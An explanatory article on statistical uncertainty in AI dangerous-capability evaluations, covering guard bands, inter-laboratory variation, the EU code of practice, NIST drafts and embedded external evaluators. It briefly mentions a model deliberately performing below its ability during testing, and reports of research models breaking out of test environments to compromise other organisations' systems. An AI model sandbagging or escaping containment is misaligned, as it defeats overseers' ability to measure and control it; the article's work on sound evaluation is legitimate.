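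The 1.7 comes from √(0.843 × 0.157/445), the largest standard deviation that chance can produce if trials are independent. The total of 445 trials is consistent with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. If every task either always succeeded or always failed, repeated attempts would add no information about new tasks, and the standard error would be √(0.843 × 0.157/89), or 3.9 points. A complete statement would also give the test dates, platform, harness version and memory limit. Extra computing resources alone raised the score by 6 points on the previous version of this benchmark.

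### Decision rules and guard bands

Suppose a safety policy allows a model's release only if it succeeds at a dangerous task less than 20% of the time. Under the simplest decision rule, which passes any model that scores below 20%, a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would pass about half the time.

A guard band is a margin between the limit and the highest result that passes. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit to 5%, the evaluator calculates

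highest passing result = limit − 1.645 × √(s_L² + s_r²/k)

where k is the number of runs. A normally distributed result falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. The values of s_L and s_r should come from a comparison at about the same score level, because chance variation depends on the score.

If that comparison gives an s_L of 2 points and an s_r of 1 point, a single result has a standard deviation of √(4 + 1) = 2.24 points. The guard band is 1.645 × 2.24 = 3.7 points, so with a limit of 20%, only a result of 16.3% or lower passes. A result of 17% does not show that the model is under the limit, because a model at exactly 20% would score 17% or lower about 9% of the time.

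| Evidence | Standard deviation | Highest passing result |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, one run | 2.24 points | 16.3% |
| One laboratory, average of three runs | 2.08 points | 16.6% |
| One laboratory, unlimited runs | 2.00 points | 16.7% |
| Four laboratories, one run each | 1.12 points | 18.2% |

More runs in one laboratory hardly reduce the uncertainty of the result, because they reduce only the contribution from s_r. Four runs spread across four laboratories reduce it more than any number of runs in one laboratory.

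The guard band also makes it harder for a safe model to pass. With one run, a model with a true rate of 15% would fail more than a quarter of the time. A model would need a true rate of 12.6% or below to have at least a 95% chance of passing. With four laboratories, the model at 15% would almost always pass, so a developer with a safe model has a reason to pay for the extra tests.

By the same reasoning, a single result proves that a model is over the limit only if it is 23.7% or higher. A result between 16.3% and 23.7% fails the test but is inconclusive, and the policy has to specify what happens then. For a dangerous capability, it is reasonable to treat the model as over the limit until someone has better evidence, because wrongly releasing it could do far more harm than a delay.

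The developer or regulator should fix the confidence level before testing. At 90% confidence the highest passing result would be 17.1%, so someone who had already seen a result of 17% could obtain a pass by choosing that level. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises related advice from the French evaluation institute that evaluators should first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change the next step.

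Repeating runs matters more when each run has few attempts. If the limit applies to a single task, an s_r of 1 point requires about 1,600 attempts per run, because √(0.2 × 0.8/1,600) = 0.01. With 100 attempts per run, s_r is 4 points and the highest passing result falls to 12.6%. Averaging three such runs raises the highest passing result to 15.0%.

All these figures are calculated as if s_L and s_r were known exactly. If s_L and s_r were estimated from four laboratories with three runs each, the multiplier would rise from 1.645 to about 2.1, and the highest passing result for a single run would be about 15.2%.

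A guard band calculated this way does not cover an error that every evaluator shares. If all of them use weak prompts, or if the model deliberately performs below its ability, every score will be too low and s_L may still be small. Evaluators have to look for such errors separately, for example by testing whether stronger prompts or better tools raise the score. They also have to test the version of the model that the policy concerns. For a policy about theft of the weights, this is the model without its filters.

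### What rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a binding requirement. The European Commission describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

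Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits companies that sign the code to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions, which is closer to rerunning an experiment than to reproducibility in the VIM's sense. A company may show reproducibility under the code through independent reproductions, by giving its materials securely to the EU's AI Office, or by using public interfaces and tools. The code lists large samples, statistical tests and repeated runs under different conditions as examples of how to show internal validity, but does not require any one of them.

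The code has firmer requirements for resources. Signatories must give evaluation teams enough computing power for re-runs and enough time, with 20 business days being appropriate in most cases. They must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable, or they search for qualified evaluators and fail to appoint any. However, external evaluators can run a completely different test, so their results may not show whether anyone else would get the company's score.

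| | Repeats | Version records | Uncertainty | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 3 and glossary | Resources for re-runs required; re-running is an example of good evidence | Evaluators must get model specifications, as appropriate | Statistical tests are an example of good evidence | External evaluation required, with exceptions; an independent rerun is an example |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | A setting that trades cost against uncertainty | Recommends documenting settings and tracking results | Recommended | Recommends sharing details and data |
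| NIST AI 800-3 | Used to separate sources of variation | Outside its subject | Methods for two kinds of accuracy | Outside its subject |
| International Network's guide | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommends logs and shared software that help others repeat the work |

The code comes closest to a guard band in Appendix 2, where a new model counts as similarly safe only if its benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Companies must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", and may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The code does not quantify either margin. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists "appropriate safety margins" in its outline for company safety frameworks, which is based partly on the code.

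Suppose one laboratory makes the code's comparison by testing both models on the same days, with three runs per model and an s_r of 1 point. If the laboratory's set-up affects both models equally, s_L cancels out of the difference between their averages. That difference then has a standard deviation of √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.82 points, which gives a guard band of 1.3 points. If the company has decided in advance that an increase of up to 2 points is immaterial, the new model's average can be at most 0.7 points above the reference model's. But set-ups do not always affect models equally, as the earlier tests of memory limits showed.

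NIST's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of AI 800-2, with comments open until 31 March. The International Network's guide, published in July, still cited that draft. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University object that the draft treats the number of attempts at each question mainly as a matter of cost. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic part of the method. They argue that two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently, because one may always fail the same tasks, so its developers can fix those failures, while the other fails different tasks each time. Their own study used five runs per task.

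The draft also notes that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as the prompt format or the task environment. These factors help make s_L large, so an evaluator could follow the advice on uncertainty and still publish a range far too narrow to predict another laboratory's score. In November 2026 NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which covers a different kind of test and is open for comments until 22 February.

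The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends making several attempts at each question and reporting a standard error or confidence interval with every result. It does not cover the interpretation of results, so it contains no decision rule. Nor does it cover agents or tests of safeguards, two of the areas where limits matter most.

One of its recommendations increases random error. As a starting point, evaluators should reserve 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score, so that they don't tune prompts on those questions. With a 500-question benchmark, that means scoring on 100 to 150 questions. Using 125 questions instead of all 500 doubles the random error, but the score is more trustworthy because nobody has tuned the prompts to those questions.

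*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a voluntary standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks, with 28 criteria in six categories. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) grades three reports from spring 2025 this way. A reporting standard can help readers notice when a test was not repeated.

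Canada's AI safety institute recommends maximum transparency about methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. Other evaluators can then repeat the test only if they receive the questions privately. For such tests, the EU code's option of sending materials to the AI Office is more realistic than publication, but it is a useful check only if the office or someone it trusts reruns the tests.

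### How three reports from 2026 measure up

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is strongest in specifying the measurand, because it labels results as obtained with or without the filters. It also gives enough detail to calculate a limit on chance variation, as above. But the developer ran every trial, so the trials can't be used to estimate s_R.

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 independently and reported how often Opus 4.8 answered instead, so Fable 5's unaided score on Humanity's Last Exam could be anywhere from 44% to 62%. If a policy limited the unaided score to 50%, no number of repeat runs would show whether Fable 5 exceeded it.

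The joint exercise on agents reported by Seah and colleagues was the best opportunity to measure disagreement between evaluators. But s_L cannot be calculated for the cybersecurity part without the institutes' separate baseline scores, nor can s_r be calculated from the single runs in the test of nine languages.

Each report therefore lacks a figure needed to calculate a guard band. The easiest improvement would be to publish scores separately for each run and each evaluator, since the tests were already done in the joint exercise.

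### Access inside the companies as a remedy

Some of the missing information exists only inside the companies that develop the models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz describes a more serious problem. Several companies had disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, and he writes that outsiders had no way to "discover, reproduce, or verify" what had happened.

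In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo tests models for safety problems and was itself moving towards this role. It argues that testing only the final version of a model misses risks that arise while the developer is using earlier versions internally, as well as risks that depend on the developer's own monitoring and procedures.

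Such access would also solve several measurement problems. An embedded evaluator could:

- record a hash of the weights, and so identify the model without relying on its name
- see the filters, numerical precision and routing, which outsiders have to record as "unknown"
- run the same questions on a quiet server and through the public endpoint, to measure how much the serving stack changes the score
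- retest an old snapshot after the company has withdrawn it from customers

Suppose a model averages 74% over three runs on a quiet server and 70% over three runs through the public endpoint, the only route available to an outside evaluator. If the repeatability standard deviation, s_r, is 1 point, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.82 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 4-point gap.

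Companies began to offer this kind of access in autumn 2026, though their terms differed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

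Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that such access produces useful results. The point in its title applies to measurement. An embedded evaluator who reports 15% on the dangerous task, with a limit of 20%, may know exactly which weights produced the score. But one team with one harness counts as only one laboratory. Readers still need s_L to know how far a second team's result might differ, and nobody can measure s_L unless another team has the same access.

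Several embedded teams could estimate s_L for a model that no outsider can reach if they ran a common test. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes four assessors, each with a separate agreed scope, which covers more subjects but produces no comparison between teams. All four could also run one short benchmark on the same internal snapshot, each with its own harness. The resulting first estimate of s_L would be rough, as in the four-laboratory example, but with short questions the work would take only a few days of staff time.

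The teams' independence matters too. The EU code requires external evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't address evaluators' fear of losing access to future models. If that fear made every embedded team a little more lenient, the teams would share an error that the guard band does not cover. Evaluators who don't depend on the company for access could help reveal this error by regrading a sample of the saved transcripts.

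Technical safeguards may eventually let more evaluators test a model without joining the company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. If such an environment also recorded hashes of the weights and the serving software, two evaluators could confirm that they had tested the same model on the same software, even months apart.
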